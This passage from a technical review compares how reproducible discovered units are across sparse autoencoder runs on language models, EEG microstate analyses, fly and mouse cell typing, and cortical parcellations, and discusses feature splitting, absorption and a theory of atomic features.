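For SAEs, researchers compare directions. Suppose two runs each return $m$ latents, with directions $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and $b_1,\dots,b_m$. The aim is to give each latent in one run its own partner $\pi(i)$ in the other, so that the average similarity

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\bigl(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)}\bigr)$$

is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently. The researcher then sets a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7, and counts the pairs above it. A quicker rule takes the nearest latent in the other run and lets several latents have the same partner. This choice matters little in practice. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules, the resulting sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

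The choice between comparing the latents' encoder weights and comparing their decoder directions matters more. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents twice, once by encoder and once by decoder. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines exceed 0.7. Gerasimov's group compares only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity, the share of latents above the threshold and the strict count side by side, which is good practice because "stability" can mean any of them.

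Two random directions in a large space almost never have a cosine as high as 0.7, even though that corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In $d$ dimensions, their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. If 131,000 random directions were compared with a given direction, even the closest would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07.

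The runs also have to start independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect that this contributed to the good matches other researchers had reported between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

### SAEs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

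They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only $0.58^8\approx 1.3\%$ would have no counterpart in all eight. So the latents must differ greatly in how often they recur, and the 42% overlap is an average over some that nearly always return and others that almost never do.

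Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. This figure isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the matching rule, model, part of the network and number of latents all differ.

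In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the overlap fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia and lower in the earliest layers and the last. Longer training doesn't seem to eliminate unstable latents, though. When Gerasimov's group trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

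Architecture matters too, but researchers disagree about how. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty (the $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$ term described earlier) overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov's results agree, and also show a cost:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active latents | Explained variance | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
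| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025, finding that TopK was more consistent. Paulo and Belrose have suggested that part of the conflict comes from latents that never become active. Some SAEs have many of these, and counting them can lower the overlap.

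### What the unstable latents are

Many of the latents that fail to recur are meaningful, so one can't simply discard them. When Paulo and Belrose automatically scored explanations of the latents, latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but some that did not recur also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short fragments of words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have known that this latent could exist.

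This is why Paulo and Belrose regard latents as a useful decomposition rather than a full list of a model's features. The results support this view well, and they count against the theory of atomic features, or at least against the idea that current SAEs can find them.

However, the unstable latents also matter less to the network. In GPT-2, they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and explanations of the unstable latents mentioned word fragments much more often. Gerasimov's group removed some stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token prediction much less.

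They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. This makes stability a better test than the interpretability scores, which Heap and colleagues found were similar for trained and random networks. Estimating stability also takes fairly little compute. *Neighbor Crowding* predicts which latents are stable from six statistics of a single run, and it ranks a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

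Gerasimov's group suggests that latents from a trained network may be unstable because several features lie in a region with few dimensions, where many sets of directions describe the data about equally well. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although every SAE found the plane itself.

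In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run also occupy much the same region as those of another run. But this region effectively spans about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so it is hardly comparable to a plane. The explanation may be right for some unstable latents, and Gerasimov's group does not claim that it covers them all. Where it is right, the region is what repeats across runs, and the individual latents are one arbitrary way of dividing it.

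### Methods built to be stable

Some researchers have tried to make SAEs repeatable by design. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real data points. In practice they first run k-means on the activations and use the cluster centres $C$ as the points:

$$D = WC,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=1 .$$

Each row of $D$ is one latent's direction. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. On DINOv2, a vision model, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed version, and both explained about 89% of the variance.

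The archetypal method prevents directions from pointing wherever they would help most, and it makes them more alike. One shared direction accounts for about 17% of the squared length of the archetypal dictionary, compared with less than 1% for the TopK dictionary. Fel and colleagues see this as useful structure, but it also makes the dictionary more redundant.

A more serious objection is that the stability may not come from the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run started from the same k-means cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave the runs different random starts on Pythia-160M, the dictionaries of archetypal SAEs became similar across runs more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart (one minus the cosine) was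 about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK.

They also found that the measure can make any two cluster centres look similar, because it uses angles from the origin and activations often lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. In Pythia, subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine between different centres from 0.36 to 0.002.

A fixed start is reasonable for an engineer who wants the same dictionary every time, but it can't show that the data support that dictionary over others. This objection doesn't apply to another of Fel's results. On collages of known objects, archetypal SAEs had latents that detected individual objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with 80 to 83% for ordinary SAEs.

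Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a different constraint, forcing the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one. This improved agreement between runs with different initializations and usually improved reconstruction too. Gerasimov's group instead pooled latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly retrained them as a new SAE, which reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Both methods look more promising than archetypal SAEs. But when researchers select a method or its latents for stability, they should expect high stability, so it is weaker evidence that the latents are real.

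### Microstates in the same person, months apart

EEG researchers usually repeat the recording rather than the clustering run. Kleinert, Koenig and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of the EEG Microstate Approach*, recorded over 500 people at rest, twice on one day and twice on another. The two days were 63 days apart on average. For each person they computed how long each microstate lasted, how often it occurred, what share of the recording it covered, and how often each microstate followed each other one. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

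$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people}+\text{variance between recordings of one person}} .$$

It is 1 if each person gets the same value every time, and near 0 if two recordings of one person differ as much as recordings of two people. Kleinert's group treats values below 0.5 as poor and above 0.75 as good. The table gives averages over the microstates, based on k-means and the first recording of each day unless stated otherwise.

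| Comparison | Durations | Occurrences | Coverage | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, group maps | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.905 | 0.509 |
| Two days, group maps | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.378 |
| Two days over six months apart, group maps | 0.852 | 0.832 | 0.801 | 0.381 |
| Two days, each person's own maps | 0.687 | 0.609 | 0.223 | 0.184 |

Durations, occurrences and coverage were reliable even after half a year, although the team used 64 electrodes on one day and 30 on the other. But only 41 people were retested after that long, and the published confidence intervals are as narrow as they would be for 525 people. For durations, the interval should run from about 0.74 to 0.92 rather than from 0.83 to 0.87. Popov and colleagues, using different software, found mostly poor reliability in 188 people over about a week.

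Transitions were unreliable throughout, which is a problem for the view that the order of microstates is a kind of syntax. Short recordings may be part of the reason. The first day yielded about 142 seconds of usable data, which at 17 microstates a second is about 2,400 microstates. With 20 kinds of transition, that is about 120 of each, and a count of 120 has a random error of about 9%. Real differences between people would be hard to detect if they were no larger than this.

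When Kleinert and colleagues averaged the maps over the whole group, they were very similar from one recording to the next. Maps of the same type, from different recordings and clustering methods, had average correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. But when the team labelled each recording with the person's own maps, the reliability of coverage fell to 0.22, which they attribute to substantial differences between people's maps. Those differences alone would not make one person's results change from day to day. Probably the individual maps also vary between recordings, or the procedure matches them to different group maps each time.

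More generally, a measurement can differ reliably between people even if the brain has no discrete states. Suppose one person's alpha rhythm is always a little slower than another's. Slower oscillations keep successive moments similar for longer, so this person will have longer microstates in every recording, whether or not the brain switches between states. Fourier surrogates made from the two people's recordings would show the same lasting difference, because they keep the spectrum. High reliability therefore supports using microstates as markers of a trait or an illness, but it is very weak evidence that they exist as separate states.

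### Cell types in a second brain

Transcriptomic types replicate if clusters found in one laboratory's cells correspond to clusters found in another's. In 2018, Megan Crow and colleagues tested this by hiding the labels in one dataset and trying to recover them from the most similar cells in others. They found evidence of replication for 24 of 45 proposed subtypes of interneuron (neurons that mostly connect locally). Broad classes of neuron are much easier to recover. The mouse brain atlas has over 5,000 clusters, most of them far finer than those classes. Yao and colleagues pooled cells from many mice before clustering, which helps average out the peculiarities of individual animals but doesn't show that each animal would yield the same clusters by itself.

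The fruit fly allows a stricter test because researchers have mapped nearly every neuron and its connections in large parts of more than one brain. The first large map, the *hemibrain*, covers about half of one female fly's brain. Researchers grouped its neurons by shape with an algorithm, reviewed the groups by hand, and proposed 5,235 types. About 90% of these types were new and were based on one side of one animal's brain.

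Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, treated each cell type from one fly as a prediction about a second fly, whose brain the FlyWire project had mapped. They re-identified 2,920 types (56%) unambiguously and another 664 (13%) only after merging or splitting them. They could not re-identify the remaining 1,651 (32%).

The team estimates that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in the second fly, so missing neurons don't explain the missing types. The boundaries that the first researchers had drawn among similar neurons failed to replicate. They had deliberately split types when in doubt, on the reasonable assumption that later researchers could merge them again. But in many cases merging was not enough, because when the second brain was included, the neurons seemed to fall into groups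 that cut across the original ones. Some of the failures occurred because neurons at the edge of the hemibrain were missing pieces, though apparently most did not.

Schlegel and colleagues responded with a new definition, under which neurons belong to one type if each of them resembles a matching group in a second brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own brain. In one part of the fly's navigation centre, this replaced 146 hemibrain types with 114, only 44% of which matched an old type exactly. Types defined this way must recur in the brains used to define them, so the proper test is whether they also recur in a brain that wasn't used. The team did something close to this by defining types from the two halves of the FlyWire brain and then adding the hemibrain. About 70% of the types needed at most minor changes.

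This seems to be the best replication of discovered units in any of the four fields. But the types are based on shape and connections, so we can't infer from this result how many transcriptomic clusters would pass a similar test.

### Parcels in half the people, and in one person

In 2011, Thomas Yeo and colleagues mapped cortical networks using brain scans of 1,000 people. They split the people into two groups of 500 and clustered each group's data separately, and the two maps were nearly identical. They also used stability to choose the number of networks. They repeatedly clustered different portions of the data, measured how much the results disagreed, and looked for numbers of networks at which the results disagreed less than at neighbouring numbers. These included seven and 17.

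If the averages of two groups of 500 people agree, that mostly shows that little noise is left. A smooth gradient would also look the same in both averages, and an algorithm that cut it into seven pieces would probably cut it in the same places.

Group averages can also hide features of individual brains. In 2017, Evan Gordon and colleagues published brain maps of ten people, each scanned at rest for about five hours. With enough minutes of scanning, maps made from separate parts of one person's data agreed well, but the maps differed between people and contained patches missing from the group average. A border on a group map may therefore be in the wrong place for a given person even if it is highly reproducible.

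### Stable clusters that are wrong

Researchers well beyond neuroscience often choose the number of clusters that gives the most stable result, as von Luxburg notes in *Clustering stability* (2010). In 2006 Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál showed why this can fail. They considered algorithms that find the best value of an objective, such as the k-means sum of squared distances. With enough data, the result is stable if a single clustering achieves the best value, and unstable if a symmetry in the data makes several clusterings tie. Neither condition depends on whether the number of clusters is right.

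For example, suppose three tight clusters of equal size lie on a line at positions 0, 4 and 10, and k-means is set to find two, so it has to merge a pair. Merging the clusters at 0 and 4 puts the centre at 2, and the squared distances to it, for one point from each cluster, add up to $2^2+2^2=8$. Merging those at 4 and 10 gives $3^2+3^2=18$. K-means minimises this sum, so with a reasonably large sample it will always merge the clusters at 0 and 4. The two-cluster solution is therefore perfectly stable, even though there are three clusters. The three-cluster solution is stable too, so stability can't be used to choose between them.

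If the middle cluster is at 5 instead, both mergers give a squared error of 12.5, so sampling variation determines which one occurs. The two-cluster solution is then unstable, and an analyst would correctly reject it, but only because the three clusters happen to be evenly spaced.

Real data are seldom exactly symmetrical, so many different numbers of clusters, including wrong ones, should be stable in a large enough sample. This weakens the argument for 7 and 17 networks, and also the argument for five microstates. Kleinert's group chose five because five maps agreed best across recordings and clustering methods. Five may be a sensible choice for comparing people, but the agreement doesn't show that there are five states.

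The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best solution, but k-means often gets stuck in a worse one. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) shows that this can help identify the true number of clusters, which is often the most stable if the clusters are well separated and the starting centres are suitably chosen. However, whether the clusters are well separated is usually the point in dispute.

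SAE training can also get stuck in one of the objective's many local optima, which Paulo and Belrose blame for the differences between seeds. Some of the instability may therefore come from the training procedure, and a latent that fails to recur may still match a real feature that the other runs missed. In Korznikov's synthetic tests, for example, most SAEs missed nearly all the rare features, although those features were all real.

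## Changing the number of units, the algorithm and the data

Using a new seed or a new group of volunteers does not change the analyst's choices, so a unit that depends on those choices will come back every time, like the cut that k-means makes across the middle of an evenly filled rectangle. To detect such a unit, researchers have to change the number of units, the algorithm or the kind of data. They have varied the number most systematically for SAEs, because they can train dictionaries of many sizes on the same network.

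### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often replaces a broad latent from a smaller one with several narrower latents, rather than keeping it and adding latents for rarer features. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. For example, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, it was replaced by three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. In *feature absorption*, the broad latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it covered.

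The pressure towards sparsity can produce both. Suppose a network represents "dog" in the direction $(1,0)$ and "labrador" in the direction $(0,1)$. Every labrador is a dog, so a text about a labrador gives the activation $(1,1)$, while a text about any other dog gives $(1,0)$. With one latent per feature, a labrador activates both latents at strength 1, which costs $1+1=2$ under an L1 penalty. If the second latent points along $(1,1)$ instead, it can rebuild a labrador by itself at strength $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The encoder only has to silence the first latent on labradors:

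$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,x_2)$$

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty, in which the "dog" latent does not activate on labradors. A limit on the number of active latents has the same effect, because this solution uses one latent for a labrador instead of two. If every breed has its own latent, the "dog" latent never activates, and the feature has split completely.

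In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. One SAE on Gemma-2-2B had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the broad latent's was, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from this latent, switching it off had little effect.

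The model therefore does represent the fact that "short" starts with S, so the feature is real, but the gap in the broad latent is an artifact. Someone who looked only at the latent's strongest examples would mistake it for a reliable detector. Absorption became more common when SAEs had more latents or were sparser.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general result for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. An optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. Splitting can also continue almost indefinitely. If a dictionary rebuilds a data point as $x=\sum_d z_d w_d$, with every $w_d$ of length one and every $z_d\ge 0$, the triangle inequality gives

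$$\lVert x\rVert\le\sum_d z_d .$$

A single latent pointing in the direction of $x$ would incur a penalty of only $\lVert x\rVert$, which is never more than the penalty for a combination of latents that reconstructs $x$. With unlimited latents, one optimal dictionary has a latent for every data point. Real SAEs have far too few latents for that, but under this penalty a researcher who keeps adding latents can't expect the splitting to stop at the network's true features.

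Dorrell also checked an SAE trained on GPT-2. Among 3,700 active latents, no pair broke the optimality condition on text like the training data, but some pairs did on French and German text and on computer code. A dictionary without nested latents is therefore poor evidence that the network has no nested features, since the penalty would remove such latents anyway.

The activation function can create units too. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents in Gemma 2 that pointed in opposite directions and were active on 10 to 50% of the data. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative values. Dorrell shows why with data that vary along one line. If activity can't be negative and the variable is at its minimum less than half the time, the optimal solution uses one latent for each side of the median. Two latents then represent one variable, so counting them as two features would be a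 mistake.

### Whether any dictionary is canonical

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do not find a *canonical* set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. The reconstruction improved if the new latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and got worse if the combined SAE was representing the same thing twice. Latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase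 "make sure".

This shows that small SAEs are incomplete, but it is only weak evidence against canonical units. A dictionary of 768 latents is unlikely to cover everything GPT-2 represents, and a canonical set could be larger than any dictionary trained so far.

The test of whether latents are atomic gave a more troubling result. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on activations. It represented each latent as a sum of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, was split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

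Dictionary learning finds components in any set of vectors, so interpretable parts are weak evidence by themselves. The meta-latents also closely resembled latents that an ordinary SAE of similar size had learned directly from GPT-2, which is better evidence. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest may be noise, or it may include something specific to Einstein that a mixture of science and Germany doesn't capture.

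Leask and colleagues' preferred explanation is the pressure for sparsity, which also causes absorption. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two to represent each object. A larger SAE can be sparser by learning nine latents for the combinations, such as "blue square", and using only one for each object. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

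### The wrong level of sparsity

If sparsity causes these problems, the number of latents allowed to be active may matter more than the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on synthetic activations with 50 features at right angles, of which 11 were active on average. Some features tended to occur together and others to exclude each other. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered every feature, while one with 18 recovered many but mixed others. When only five latents could be active, every latent was a mixture of features.

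How the latents mix features depends on how the features are correlated. In a smaller example with five features, two active on average, lowering the SAE's limit on active latents from an average of 2 to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, each of their latents took on some of its direction, and when it tended to be absent, they took on some of the opposite direction. In a language model, a negative correlation could put a negative "Harry Potter" component into a latent for French poetry.

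The mixtures reconstruct the data better than the true features do, so better training would not help. With five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit on active latents is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training that starts there moves away. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, and at low limits this comparison would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

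The number of active features in a real network is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number of active latents using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, which rises when latents share components. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true number. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and probes built from the latents also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so they are probably too sparse.

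The evidence for 200 active latents is weaker than the evidence from synthetic data. In one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and with 750 active latents, some seemed to improve while others got worse, so a single number may not suit all of them. The evidence for 200 also conflicts with the seed experiments, in which fewer latents reappeared when more were allowed to be active. Those experiments used smaller models or different layers, but one setting may not produce latents that are both clean and repeatable.

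### The theory of atomic features

The best reply to the sceptics is Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a postulate about the network, not about SAEs. Every activation $f(x)$ is exactly a sum

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions, the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any input. They call these features atoms. The directions must also be different enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them nearly cancels. Formally, for some constant $\gamma>0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

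$$\lVert Av\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert ,$$

where the columns of $A$ are the $a_i$. This makes the features readable. If two descriptions $z$ and $z'$ gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $A(z-z')$ would be zero, so $z-z'$ would have to be zero as well.

Older theorems already gave partial guarantees of this kind. In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad considered a dictionary that is already known, and showed that a description with $K$ active features is the sparsest possible if

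$$K<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between two directions. That is a strict condition. Among 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.12, so the guarantee would cover only four active features. Later theorems showed that the dictionary itself is unique under suitable conditions, but they compared it only with rivals of the same size and sparsity.

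Peng and colleagues consider alternative dictionaries that can differ in size from the original. They prove that no alternative can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions must sometimes use at least $2K$ active features, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ is the same as the original. Their proof does not rule out larger dictionaries that use at least $K$ active features.

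The proof needs a strong assumption, which Peng and colleagues call richness. Every set of $K$ atoms must occur together somewhere, and their strengths must vary independently enough to fill the space those atoms span. In the coloured-shapes example from Leask and colleagues, if "blue" and "square" always have strength 1, their sum is always the same vector, and a single "blue square" latent describes it exactly. The nine-latent dictionary then uses one active latent where the atoms use two. If the strengths vary separately, the sums fill a plane, which one direction can't cover. So the theorem assumes that networks don't behave like the fixed-strength example, rather than refuting it.

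### What smaller dictionaries should recover

Real SAEs are probably smaller than $M$ and never reconstruct perfectly. The *recovery principle*, the second main theorem, covers such dictionaries. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms ordered from most to least common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

that is, if the atom is common enough compared with all the atoms beyond the $m$-th put together. As $m$ grows, the sum on the right shrinks, so more atoms qualify and those that already qualified still do. The SAE must have the right sparsity and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. No atom may depend entirely on another, so whenever one is active, any other must have a reasonable chance of being absent. The strengths must also be spread out instead of concentrated at a few values.

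The theorem guarantees very little at realistic sizes. With 32 active features, the constant $C$ constructed in the proof exceeds $10^{70}$, so the guarantee covers an atom only if the atoms left over are practically never active. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and SAEs in their simulations recovered far more atoms than it guarantees. The theorem is therefore more useful for making qualitative predictions than for deciding whether to trust a particular SAE.

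A further theorem allows nested features, such as "dog" and "labrador". It implies that a large enough SAE will have one latent active on all dogs and another on labradors, which seems to contradict absorption. The two results can both be true because their assumptions differ. In the absorbed solution, the "dog" latent's activity is the strength of "dog" minus that of "labrador". This difference is zero when the two are equal, as in the example above, but negative when "labrador" is stronger, and latents can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that the child feature is sometimes stronger than its parent. They also limit the number of active latents instead of using the L1 penalty that Dorrell studies. Which theorem is relevant depends on the SAE and on how feature strengths vary in real networks.

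### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that a computer can compare texts. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and matched latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, with the usual threshold of 0.7.

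If common atoms persist, many latents of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% in the Gemini model and 69% in the Nvidia model had a match in all five larger SAEs. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, the shares were 49% and 39%.

Atoms should also appear when the training texts change. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components, with a median of 1%. Principal components are a fairly weak baseline because they depend heavily on the exact variances in the data. Some pairs of collections also shared much of their text, and one collection contained all the others, so the matches near 59% probably overstate the support for the theory.

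The most surprising prediction is that, when features are nested, a parent feature that disappears through splitting should reappear in an even larger SAE. The table tracks the latent closest to "starts with a" in the Gemini model.

| Latents in the SAE | Active at once | Words in "ab-" detected | Words in "ap-" detected | Words in "as-" detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
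| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had taken over most of the words. The last row had both those narrow latents and a broad one. The two largest SAEs were also best, on average, at detecting continents, countries and groups of species.

However, the larger SAEs also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from too strict a limit on how many latents can be active, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The return of the lost parent feature is therefore not clear evidence for an effect of size.

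The theory also reverses the relation between small and large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues argue that large SAEs combine the simpler latents of small ones, while Peng and colleagues argue that small SAEs contain mixtures, which they call molecules, and that large SAEs separate them. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responded to mathematical transformations, the Transformers films and electrical transformers, all of which had their own latents in the largest SAE.

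Writing one set of vectors as sums of another doesn't show which set is fundamental, because the second set can often be written as sums of the first. The angles between related latents are more informative. If the latents for "ab-" and "ap-" both contained an "a" component, they should point in similar directions. The median cosine between latents of this kind was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the largest, which is evidence that they are atoms, at least for first letters. The experiment of Leask and colleagues is worth repeating with looser sparsity, because their SAEs grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44.

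Atoms could exist even though SAEs that differ only in their seed have low overlap. According to the theory, every run finds the common atoms, while the rest of the dictionary goes to rare ones that no run recovers reliably. In the Gemini model, 92% of latents matched across seeds at size 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768, as one would expect if larger dictionaries include more of the rare atoms. The latents that persisted across sizes were also the more common ones. At size 32,768, changing the seed lost nearly as many latents as moving to larger SAEs did, so most of the turnover at that size seems to come from training rather than size.

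The data are consistent with this answer but don't establish it. An SAE is trained on more examples of common patterns than of rare ones, so it would learn the common ones more reliably even if none of them were atoms. A common mixture could persist in the same way if its parts rarely occur separately.

Results from embedding models also don't settle the main dispute. Most SAE research concerns models that generate text, which have a vector for every token at every layer and use these vectors in later layers. An embedding is a final output, trained so that similar texts have similar vectors, and it may well be closer to a simple sum of topics. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. So far, the theory has shown that much of the instability of SAEs is compatible with fixed features, which is an important result, but it hasn't shown that language models have them.

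### Microstates from other algorithms

Neuroscientists can't add templates by the thousand, but they can change the algorithm. von Wegner, Knaut and Laufs (2018), in *EEG Microstate Sequences From Different Clustering Algorithms Are Information-Theoretically Invariant*, took two minutes of resting EEG from each of 20 people and found four maps in five ways. Besides the usual modified k-means, they used:

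- A hierarchical method that starts with every map as its own cluster and repeatedly dissolves the worst one.
- K-medoids, which requires every template to be a map that actually occurred.
- Principal component analysis, which requires the templates to be at right angles.
- Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources.

They then labelled the recordings with each set of templates. The maps, the explained variance and the overall balance of the labels partly depended on the algorithm. The choice of algorithm hardly affected the statistics of the label sequence, including how unpredictable the next label is given the previous ones, how much information a label gives about a later one, and how long such dependence lasts. Von Wegner and colleagues conclude that these properties are inherent features of microstate sequences from resting EEG.

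Von Wegner and colleagues compared the algorithms using only quantities that stay the same when the labels are swapped, because some algorithms gave maps that they couldn't clearly identify as A, B, C or D. Principal components, for example, are at right angles by construction, and there is no reason why brain states should be. If principal components give the same sequence statistics as the standard maps, those statistics can't favour the standard maps over others, and they tell us more about the recording than about the microstates.

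One possible cause is the alpha rhythm, which, at 10 cycles a second, reverses the field every 50 milliseconds. Because the analysis ignores polarity, the same label tends to return at that interval no matter which templates the analyst uses.

The algorithms also share many assumptions. All five took maps from the peaks of global field power as input and assigned one template to each moment by spatial correlation. A *hidden Markov model* differs more from these algorithms. It assumes that the brain is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own pattern of activity and its own probabilities of moving to the others, and it estimates the patterns and the switching together. When Jajcay and Hlinka compared algorithms on EEG, the hidden Markov model's results differed most from the rest.

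In 2022, Nicolas Coquelet and colleagues recorded MEG and EEG simultaneously from people at rest, and compared microstates with hidden Markov states based on the slowly changing strength of the signals. The two sets of states differed in location and timing. The hidden Markov states lasted about 100 to 200 milliseconds and resembled known brain networks, while the microstates reflected shorter bursts of synchronised activity. The group regards the methods as complementary because they are sensitive to events on different scales.

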